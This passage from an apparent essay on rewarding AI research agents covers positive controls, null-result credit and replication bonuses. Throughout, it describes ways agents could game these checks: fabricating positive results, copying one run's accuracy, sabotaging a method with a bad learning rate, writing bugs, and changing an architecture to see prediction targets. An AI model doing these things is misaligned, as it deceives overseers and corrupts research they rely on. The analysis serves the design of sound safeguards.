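| C | Old method, with enough wrong labels in the training data to lower accuracy by one point | A loss of about one point |
| D | Old method again, with different seeds | No difference as large as one point |

Group C contains the planted effect, whose size the developer has already measured in many runs. The agent writes the analysis program and freezes it. A separate executor then assigns the seeds, trains the models, gives the groups random names and passes only the final accuracies to the program. The program has to find the accuracy loss in group C and correctly report that group D is within one point of group A. With 12 runs per group, a sound program will pass both checks more than 95% of the time.

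The developer also runs the old and new methods once from the same seed, with settings that make training exactly repeatable. If the two finished models have identical weights, the new method never took effect. The planted effect would miss this fault because a positive control tests only the parts of the experiment it passes through. The wrong labels enter through the data, while a broken switch for the new method affects only group B. The program would therefore detect the loss in group C and still report a convincing null result for group B.

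If everything passes, the agent's reward depends on precision. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between B and A should extend about 0.35 points on each side of the estimate, and the developer might give the full reward for any margin up to 0.5 points. The agent earns the same reward whether the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out a gain worth having, or from 0.9 to 1.6, which shows a real gain. It also earns the same for an interval from 0.4 to 1.1, which leaves open whether the gain is big enough, because the study was as precise as planned. With only three runs per group, the interval would usually be too wide to earn the full reward.

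Positive results have to pass the same checks, including the planted effect, even though the low-effort studies that the checks are meant to catch report null results. If the checks wrongly failed 5% of sound studies and only null results had to pass them, a sound null result would earn 5% less reward on average than a positive one. The agent would again have a small reason to prefer positive findings, and a larger one if it expected its own controls to fail.

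The agent still has several ways to cheat. It could recognise the planted group if the same wrong labels appeared in every study, so the developer should vary the plant, for instance by removing some training images instead. It could copy one run's accuracy 12 times to make the interval narrow, so the executor, not the agent, has to assign the seeds and record the results. The hardest trick to stop is giving the new method a bad learning rate, because the method runs, the weights change and all the controls pass, but the null result is still worthless. It helps to require an equal tuning budget for both methods. It also helps to ask the agent to reproduce a gain already shown with the new method, but this isn't possible for a method that nobody has tried before.

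These controls raise the number of training runs from 24 to 48, so the reward has to be large enough to make up for the extra runs. A developer with many agents could save compute by planting effects in a random quarter of studies without telling the agents which ones. That would discourage deliberately weak experiments, but it would leave honest mistakes undetected in the other three quarters.

### A society that gave null results equal credit

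In the largest published record of null results from agents, agents could get credit without passing any of these checks. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories. The agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for 12 weeks and produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on language models small enough that anyone could rerun the code. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results in detail.

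Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, about half the share that Scheel and colleagues found in psychology's Registered Reports.

Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% misread a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Requiring an equivalence test would have blocked that claim when there was too little data to support it. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, an online service refused thousands of requests because they arrived too fast, and the agents plotted the errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A positive control using a model known to improve would have shown the same collapse and revealed the fault.

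Running the code to check results worked much better than reading the paper. The agents founded their own journal, whose referees saw only the text. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these mentioned the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms rated as major and 24 of the 120 rated as minor. Another agent audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

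Ahmad and colleagues also had two language models rate 202 of the agents' papers against matched human preprints from the same months, on a 10-point scale and with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims matched to the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

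The overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating studies. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters also judged only the text. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a basic check using papers with scrambled words, so small differences in these scores mean little.

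The gap in originality was much larger within one topic, continual learning, which is about training models on new tasks without losing old skills. There, 90% of 166 human conference papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The human papers had passed selection by leading conferences and the agents' studies had not, which must account for part of the difference. But 76% of the human papers also proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test set-up the agents had built themselves.

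No laboratory in the study gave more credit for positive results, so we can't tell from the data whether equal credit made the agents honest about failure or made them lazy. The low share of positive results, 22.6%, is also compatible with very different kinds of research. If each study ran a single planned test at the 5% level, we can estimate how many of the hypotheses were true with the same arithmetic as for Registered Reports, but the answer depends on the tests' power. With 80% power, about 23% of the hypotheses were true and most of the null results were correct, which would be a success for equal credit. With 30% power, about 70% were true and the agents missed most of the effects they were looking for, which would be the flood of easily produced null results that critics fear.

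The agents may also not have set out to test for the absence of an effect. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis unprompted, though humans sometimes do. If the 936 agents also never proposed null hypotheses unprompted, most of their null results were failed attempts to find an effect. Such studies rarely include the sample size or the bounds needed to show that an effect is absent, which would help explain why so many abstracts overclaimed.

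A developer could test which of these explanations is right by giving the same tasks, some with planted effects of known size, to two sets of laboratories. One set would receive the same reward for any result, and the other would receive more for positive results. If the equally rewarded laboratories missed more of the planted effects, equal rewards would be encouraging weak experiments. If they missed no more but reported fewer false positives, equal rewards would be working as intended.

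### Selling null results

In a market, a null result would earn money only if somebody wanted it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose such a market in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They argue that agents need to share failures even more than people do, because agents built on similar models tend to have similar ideas and would waste resources on the same dead ends. Agents can also write up a failed experiment quickly, whereas a scientist has to take time from a more promising project.

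Information is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a finding is worth without seeing it, and once they've seen it they have no reason to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. It is especially severe for null results, whose whole value may lie in one sentence. For example, a company can't advertise its discovery that a certain molecule doesn't work as a catalyst without giving the discovery away.

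Tomašev and colleagues suggest a registry that stores a hash of the settings of every experiment an institution runs. An agent planning a new experiment hashes its own settings and looks for a match. A match shows that someone has already run the experiment, but not what they found, and the agent can then pay to unlock the data. Since the agent agrees to pay before learning the result, the experiment's price can't depend on it. However, any difference in how two institutions describe the same experiment produces a different hash, so institutions would first need a shared standard for recording settings.

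According to the same proposal, subsidising null results leads people to produce too many of them. An agent could run large numbers of meaningless experiments and wait for the fees. Covering every possible experiment would be impractical, but a clever agent could predict which ones others were about to try and run them first. A company might also register false failures to steer its rivals away from a promising idea.

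Even honest null results can do this kind of harm if they come from small studies. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, and each true one has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If the registry holds 1,000 null results from studies with 20 cases per group, about 470 of them would be real effects that the studies missed. With 175 cases per group, about 170 would be. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that records of past failures speed agents up but can also stop them from returning to an idea that would work under slightly different conditions. They suggest paying a premium only for results with a full record of the experimental conditions, and letting the value of some findings decline with age.

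Their main safeguard is "epistemic staking". An institution that registers a failed experiment for sale must put down a deposit proportional to the fee it asks for, which it loses if an audit finds that the data were false or mass-produced. Suppose a worthless null result costs nothing to make, the deposit is four times the fee, and an audit always detects the fraud and cancels the fee. By the same reasoning as for agents that fabricate, the seller then breaks even when 20% of results are audited. With a deposit of nine times the fee, the seller breaks even at 10%. These rates don't depend on the size of the fee, because the deposit grows with it.

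The seller should lose the deposit for a false record or a failed control, but not for a sound study that missed a real effect by chance. An auditor who only checked whether the result could be reproduced would approve most cheap studies, because repeating a study with 20 cases per group will usually give another null result even if the effect is real. If the auditor instead ran a much larger study and took the deposit whenever it found an effect, honest sellers would lose deposits too, because even with 80% power, 17% of null results would be wrong by chance alone.

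Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that deposits favour rich institutions, which can afford to lock up money for a long time and can spread the risk over many projects. A developer who runs all the agents can avoid this by lending each one its deposit, which makes staking an ordinary fine. The problem remains between companies, where a small laboratory with a few expensive, well-controlled null results may be unable to afford the deposits needed to sell them.

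## Whether result-blind rewards can teach an agent which hypotheses to test

Suppose an agent can test two families of hypotheses about how to train a better image classifier. In the first family 5% are true, and in the second 30% are. The agent can design equally good experiments for both, and for now assume that every experiment gives the right answer. Spending 100 experiments on the first family would produce about 5 discoveries, while spending them on the second would produce about 30. The developer therefore wants the agent to prefer the second family, unless a discovery in the first is worth six times as much.

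Suppose an agent can choose between two families of experiments, and the second yields positive results 25 percentage points more often. A result-blind reward gives the agent no reason to choose the second family, because it earns the same either way. A bonus of one point for each positive result would give it a reason, since it would earn 0.25 points more on average for each experiment from that family. But an agent with a null result would gain one point by reporting a positive one. A smaller bonus shrinks both amounts in proportion, so the incentive to fabricate stays four times as large as the incentive to choose well.

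A grader who knew the two success rates could score plans from the second family higher without looking at any study's own result, but it is unclear where the grader would learn those rates.

### Why review before the results favours safer questions

Grant reviewers face the same difficulty. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) modelled how the timing of peer review affects which questions scientists choose. They assume that a result is valuable if it changes what people believe. An experiment's expected value is then the average change in belief across its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. This value depends on whose probabilities and whose beliefs are used.

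In their example, an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars. Among researchers in the field, 70% are convinced there is none and 30% are equally convinced there is. Learning the answer is worth 1 to a researcher who was wrong and 0 to one who was right.

| Who values the experiment | Value |
|---|---|
| A researcher who only wants to learn | 0 |
| A researcher who wants to publish and believes there is no life | 0.3 |
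| A researcher who wants to publish and believes there is life | 0.7 |
| Grant reviewers thinking of what they themselves would learn | 0 |
| Grant reviewers thinking of what the whole field would learn | 0.42 |

A researcher who holds a minority view expects to surprise 70% of the field, and can receive a reward for that surprise once the result is in. Reviewers who judge the proposal use their own probabilities, so the researcher's confidence does not affect their assessment.

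The Brier score, which Gross and Bergstrom use in a second example, makes it possible to apply this to the two families. If the community gives a hypothesis a probability r and an experiment settles the question, the change in belief is worth (1 − r)² if the hypothesis is true and r² if it is false. An agent that puts the probability at p therefore expects

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

while reviewers who share the community's view expect r(1 − r). Suppose that the reviewers think both families have a 5% success rate, and only the agent knows that the second has 30%. The reviewers value any experiment from either family at 0.05. The agent expects an experiment from the second family to be worth 0.27 once the result is known, almost six times as much. A reward paid after the results would therefore use the agent's knowledge, and one paid at approval would not. But the later reward would also be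 0.90 for a positive result and close to zero for a null one, which brings back the reason to fabricate.

The reviewers' formula is highest at r = 0.5, so researchers who need approval do best with questions that reviewers consider evenly balanced. Those who need to publish do best where they disagree with their peers, unless the field is so certain that it would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that Registered Reports will screen out risky experiments just as grant review does. They don't claim that this would be bad for science overall.

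The instructions to reviewers also matter. In the model, reviewers who consider only what they themselves would learn reject experiments that would settle a controversy, because each side already feels sure of the answer. Reviewers favour these experiments when they consider what the whole field would learn. A developer can tell a panel of AI judges to consider the whole field, but if the judges are copies of one model, they may fail to identify where researchers disagree.

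Studies of human reviewers fit the prediction that they avoid risk. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) had reviewers evaluate mock assessments of proposals, and the risks predicted their scores more strongly than the strengths did. *Choose Your Moments* points out that funding agencies usually average reviewers' scores, which hurts novel proposals because they rarely get high marks from everyone. The low scores from Research City's boldness judge could reflect the same caution or a lack of bold proposals.

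The model assumes that everyone interprets the evidence in the same way, that the questions are equally important and that each researcher chooses only once. It also assumes that researchers always report their results honestly, so we can't use it to compare the benefit of bolder questions with the harm from fabricated answers.

### Whether guaranteed acceptance makes risk safe

Supporters of result-blind rewards claim the opposite, that an agent is freer to test an unlikely idea if a null result doesn't reduce its reward. A survey that Gross and Bergstrom cite gives this some support. Among scientists who had received rapid grants for COVID-19 research, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot" if they had steady, unconstrained funding at their current level, and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

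The two claims concern different stages. Guaranteed pay protects a researcher from a disappointing result, but only after a sceptical panel has approved the plan. The scientists in the survey were imagining money that didn't require approval. A developer could offer agents something similar by letting each use part of its compute on whatever it chooses.

Choosing a safe hypothesis probably also matters less to an agent in training than to a scientist. A few failed projects in a row can end a career, so a scientist may avoid a risky project even if such risks are worth taking on average. A training algorithm averages over thousands of attempts, so a run of bad luck has little effect. Removing the bonus for positive results still removes the agent's incentive to favor hypotheses that are almost certainly true. But it only makes the agent indifferent between risky and safe questions, and doesn't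 teach it which risks are worth taking.

### What agents choose when every experiment runs

How much a developer needs to teach agents depends on how well they already choose which hypotheses to test. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five small experiments each time. For each experiment, it registered a hypothesis, a method and an event that would count as success, such as a difference above a certain threshold. It then stated the probability of each event and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile it judged them. One model's provider refused a request, which left 415 experiments.

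A separate executor carried out each experiment without seeing the forecasts or the ranking. Kanke then deleted the submitted results and reran the executor's code on a new machine. All but three experiments produced a result. The executor attempted even the lowest-ranked experiments, which is unusual but useful, because a developer who runs only the experiments an agent ranks highest can't learn whether the others were better.

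Three language models audited the results, and two of them had also searched for earlier work before the experiments ran. By their combined judgments, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. Always predicting the success rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the results. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well. The agents' score was better by 0.006, with a confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The average forecast of all six models, each given only the paper and the plans, scored 0.179, which was better than the agents' score. If a developer had rewarded these agents for how much they outperformed an outside forecaster,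 the agents would have received almost no reward. Kanke notes that the design may partly explain the small advantage, because each plan had to be complete enough for another model to carry out.

The rankings were no more impressive. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written first would have worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank the whole list in roughly the order they had written it. They also favoured experiments that were likely to succeed. The event occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices.

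### Success that depends on the threshold

A bonus for positive results requires a definition of success, and in Kanke's study each agent wrote its own. Four proposals tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three language models later reviewed the evidence and agreed that it supported the hypothesis in all four cases. Three of the proposals had set their success threshold at 5 percentage points and met it, but the fourth had set its threshold at 8 and failed.

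The larger models differed consistently in how strict they were.

| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments proposed | 140 | 135 |
| Required a bound of the confidence interval to pass the threshold | 122 | 5 |
| Went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious | 84 | 17 |
| Success rate among sound experiments | 25% | 52% |

A reward for success would give the second pair about twice as much per sound experiment, although the first pair set stricter tests and had more original ideas. Training on that reward would push every model towards lower thresholds and more predictable questions. The reward would also give no credit for useful failures, although half of the sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. The reviewers did, however, recommend a larger follow-up study more often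 for the second pair's experiments.

Kanke's labels all come from language models, and there was no human group for comparison. As a check, another model planted a defect in copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the altered copies and flagged none of the originals. The rankings had no consequences, so the agents may have put little thought into them. Nobody rewarded the agents, so the study measures the judgement models already have, not what a reward could teach them.

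### Hypotheses that models rarely propose

A reward also can't reinforce an idea that the agent never has. In the survey by Evans and colleagues, 26 language models proposed hypotheses based on the puzzle and background of recent papers. Every model proposed null hypotheses, such as a claim that a treatment has no effect, less often than the people who wrote the papers, who rarely proposed them either. Systems that could search the web did no better. Evans and colleagues write in their abstract that no model proposed a null hypothesis spontaneously, but their detailed results are less absolute. They think that models learned this tendency from a literature that leaves out most null findings.

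Testing a null hypothesis can be very informative. If researchers are 90% sure that a treatment works and an experiment shows conclusively that it doesn't, the change in belief is worth 0.81 on the scale above. An agent would receive the full result-blind reward for that experiment, but it has to propose the experiment first. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a null hypothesis, and training compares eight proposals at a time. Fewer than 1% of the groups will contain one, so the algorithm will rarely reinforce such proposals. The developer could more easily ask for some null hypotheses in the prompt.

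### Borrowing judgement from people

Human judgement may help when neither the agent nor its grader knows which questions are promising. *TIGER* (2026) trains a reward model on one researcher's judgements of research ideas, then trains an idea generator to score well with it. Before scoring, another model rewrites each idea in neutral words so that the generator can't gain from persuasive style. A separate penalty applies to proposals that present an expected outcome as an established result. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses feedback from the research community rather than from one researcher. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trains a model using a learned measure of impact. Three other language models rated its ideas higher for impact than those of a model trained only to imitate examples.

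The agent can't earn these rewards by fabricating evidence, because it runs no experiments and other people supply the evidence. Results still affect the rewards indirectly, because papers with more positive findings received more citations in O'Mahony's comparison. A model trained to predict citations may therefore learn to favour hypotheses that sound likely to succeed.

Scientists' own ratings also favour hypotheses that seem likely to be true. In the survey by Evans and colleagues, a hypothesis's perceived probability of being true had about two and a half times as much influence as its novelty on whether a scientist wanted to adopt it. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. A reward based on such ratings would favour a family with a 30% success rate over one with 5%, as the developer wants, but it would favour one with 95% even more.

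A reward model can at least learn these preferences. Evans and colleagues trained one that predicted with 67% accuracy which of two ideas a scientist would consider more probable, while the leading general-purpose reward models stayed close to chance. But this accuracy measures how well the model predicts scientists' beliefs, not the results of experiments.

### Rewarding the results directly

One alternative to result-blind rewards is to reward ideas for how well they work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A model proposed improvements to two methods for training language models, and a separate automated system wrote the code, ran it and returned a score. In one task, the score was the trained model's accuracy on maths problems.

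The average score rose during training, but the best score didn't. The model increasingly proposed a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an idea scored zero if its code failed to run, which helps explain this shift. Suppose a small adjustment always runs and reaches an accuracy of 0.50, while a bolder idea reaches 0.69 but runs only 60% of the time. The bolder idea averages 0.41, so training favours the adjustment, even though a researcher would rather have the more accurate method.

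A result-dependent reward can therefore teach caution too. Si and colleagues had more success with a search that built on the best ideas so far without changing any model's weights. It raised the maths accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students in a graduate course. The search used stronger models than the training experiment did, so its greater success may not be due to the method alone.

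The model that proposed the ideas never handled the results, but its ideas could still interfere with the measurement. During early development, models several times changed the architecture so that the trained model could see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues prevented this by fixing the evaluation settings and making the trained model predict one word fragment at a time. In the maths task, they kept the scoring code in a file that the executor could not read or change.

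### Rewarding surprise

Another option is to reward unexpected results, whether they support the hypothesis or contradict it. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a system built at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explores a dataset without being given a question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and measures how much the result changes a language model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

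To do this, the system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, once before it sees the result and again afterwards. Suppose it asks ten times at each stage, and the model answers yes 8 times before and once after. The formula adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the count, so the belief starts at

(8 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.75

and, with both sets of answers combined, ends at

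(8 + 1 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 0.45.

The belief has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as a surprise. If the model had answered yes three times afterwards, the belief would have ended at 0.55 and the result would not have counted. A search algorithm then tries branches that have already produced surprises more often, while still trying others.

On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods using the same reward. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering were also surprised by 67% of the discoveries. When the search instead relied on the model's direct judgement of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, people were surprised only 11% to 21% of the time. Most surprises involved a hypothesis that the model had rated as likely to be true but the data did not support. A surprise reward can therefore favour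 null results, unlike a bonus for positive findings.

For a hypothesis that everyone doubts, however, only a positive result is surprising. In the example, if a model correctly assigned low probabilities to the hypotheses in both families, 5% of the results from the first and 30% from the second would be surprising. The reward would lead the agent to the better family, but it would be the same as a bonus for positive results and would give the agent the same incentive to fabricate them.

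The agent also controls nearly everything the reward depends on. In AutoDiscovery, one model states the beliefs and writes the code that produces the evidence, and a bug can be as surprising as a discovery. Two annotators who checked 175 experiments on one dataset found that the code carried out the plan correctly in 98% of them, but errors can still be more common among the surprising results. If 2% of experiments contain an error, and those experiments surprise the model half of the time while sound ones do so 10% of the time, about 9% of the surprises come from errors. Agarwal and colleagues used the reward only to guide a search, but an agent trained on it could learn to write such bugs, or to claim initial doubt about hypotheses it actually believed. To prevent this, a developer could take the initial belief from an outside forecaster and have a separate executor run the experiment.

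### Bonuses for results that replicate

A developer can also delay the bonus until someone else has repeated the experiment with new data. Suppose both the original study and the replication have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows how often an honest agent would earn the bonus.

| Rule for the bonus | First family (5% true) | Second family (30% true) |
|---|---|---|
| A positive result replicates | 3% | 19% |
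| Any result replicates | 89% | 84% |

The first rule strongly favours the second family. The second rule slightly favours the first family, although that rule sounds fairer to null results. In the first family, almost every study and its replication come out null. The bonus can teach the agent where discoveries are only if it depends on the direction of the result.

Replication reduces the incentive to fabricate results but doesn't remove it. If an agent gets a null result in the second family and reports a positive one, the replication still has an 11% chance of coming out positive, because the original study may have missed a real effect or the replication may produce a false positive. If the agent claims a positive result without running the experiment, the chance is 27.5%, since it hasn't learned anything that counts against the hypothesis. The developer therefore also needs to penalize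 failed replications, and the penalty has to be at least 38% of the bonus to make the second kind of fabrication unprofitable.

That penalty also falls on honest agents, because about 30% of honest positive results in this family would fail to replicate. With a penalty of 40% of the bonus, an honest agent still expects to earn 16% of the bonus per experiment, before the cost of running it. The required penalty is higher in a family where more of the hypotheses are true, because claims made without evidence are then right more often.

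The replicator has to collect its own data. In Kim's materials experiment, repeating the work with the same files would only have confirmed the defective entry. The replicator also has to earn the same reward whether it confirms or refutes the finding, as the skeptics in Research City do. If replications are expensive, the developer can repeat a random fifth of the positive results and make the bonus and penalty five times as large, but the agent then learns more slowly, as it does with rare audits.

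### Giving the choice to a separate selector

The developer could also keep the proposing agent's reward result-blind and train another model on the results to decide which proposals to run. *HARPA* (2025) trains a scorer on the outcomes of automated experiments and uses it to rank new proposals. The scorer learns which experiments an agent can carry out successfully, not which hypotheses are true. Used alone, it could steer research towards easy experiments, much as the zero score for failed code did.

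Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used a selector to look for better results. Their research agent writes 15 candidate programs at each step. The selector, a language model, compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner runs. The selector's weights never change, but it reads the scores of earlier attempts before it chooses. A second version also runs five-minute pilot experiments. The researchers tested both versions on 20 machine learning tasks, with 24 hours of computing for each attempt at a task. On their scale, a score of 1 matches the best published result.

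| How the agent chose which candidate to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Selector that reads earlier scores | 0.711 |
| Selector that also runs pilots | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best validation score | 0.748 |

The last row is an ideal case that ignores the time spent on the 14 rejected candidates. The selector with pilots achieved about 70% of the improvement in that ideal case. The gains are modest, and a run with either selector beat an unguided run only 59% of the time. Still, they show that a model can improve the choice of experiments by reading past results, without anyone rewarding the proposing agent for a positive finding. Foster and colleagues had the selector compare candidates because language models were unreliable at predicting actual scores.

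Suppose the developer has run 100 experiments from each family and recorded 5 successes in the first and 30 in the second. The selector uses this record to decide what to fund, and the agent receives the same reward for every funded study it carries out well. The agent can then learn to propose hypotheses from the second family because they get funded more often. Its reward therefore depends on the results of earlier studies, though not on the result of the current one.

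Those earlier results give an agent that plans ahead a small reason to cheat. If it turns one null result in the first family into a positive one, the recorded success rate rises from 5% to 6%. If the chance of funding equals the recorded rate, one false result hardly affects the next proposal, but it would bring one extra grant over 100 later proposals from that family. To remove this incentive, the developer has to have someone else run the experiments and calculate the results, so that the agent can't alter the record.

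Even an independent record can contain mistakes. Kanke reran the executors' own code, which would repeat any error in it. The auditors judged 18% of one executor's experiments unsound, compared with 3% of the other's. A selector trained on such results might learn which hypotheses an executor tends to get wrong.

A selector can also drop a good idea too soon. A family of ideas with a 30% success rate has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. If the selector then stops choosing it, no new results will correct the mistake. The developer can prevent this by choosing some proposals at random. Random choices also make the record more reliable, because otherwise the favoured ideas get more attempts and therefore more chances to succeed. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the past runs they used to develop their selector.

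Experiments chosen at random are affordable when each one is small. In Kanke's study, a model working alone proposed, ran and reran five experiments for about $15 on average, or roughly $3 each, excluding audits. Where a single experiment takes months, a selector would have few results to learn from, and the developer would have to rely more on scientists' judgement, including their preference for ideas that seem likely to be true.
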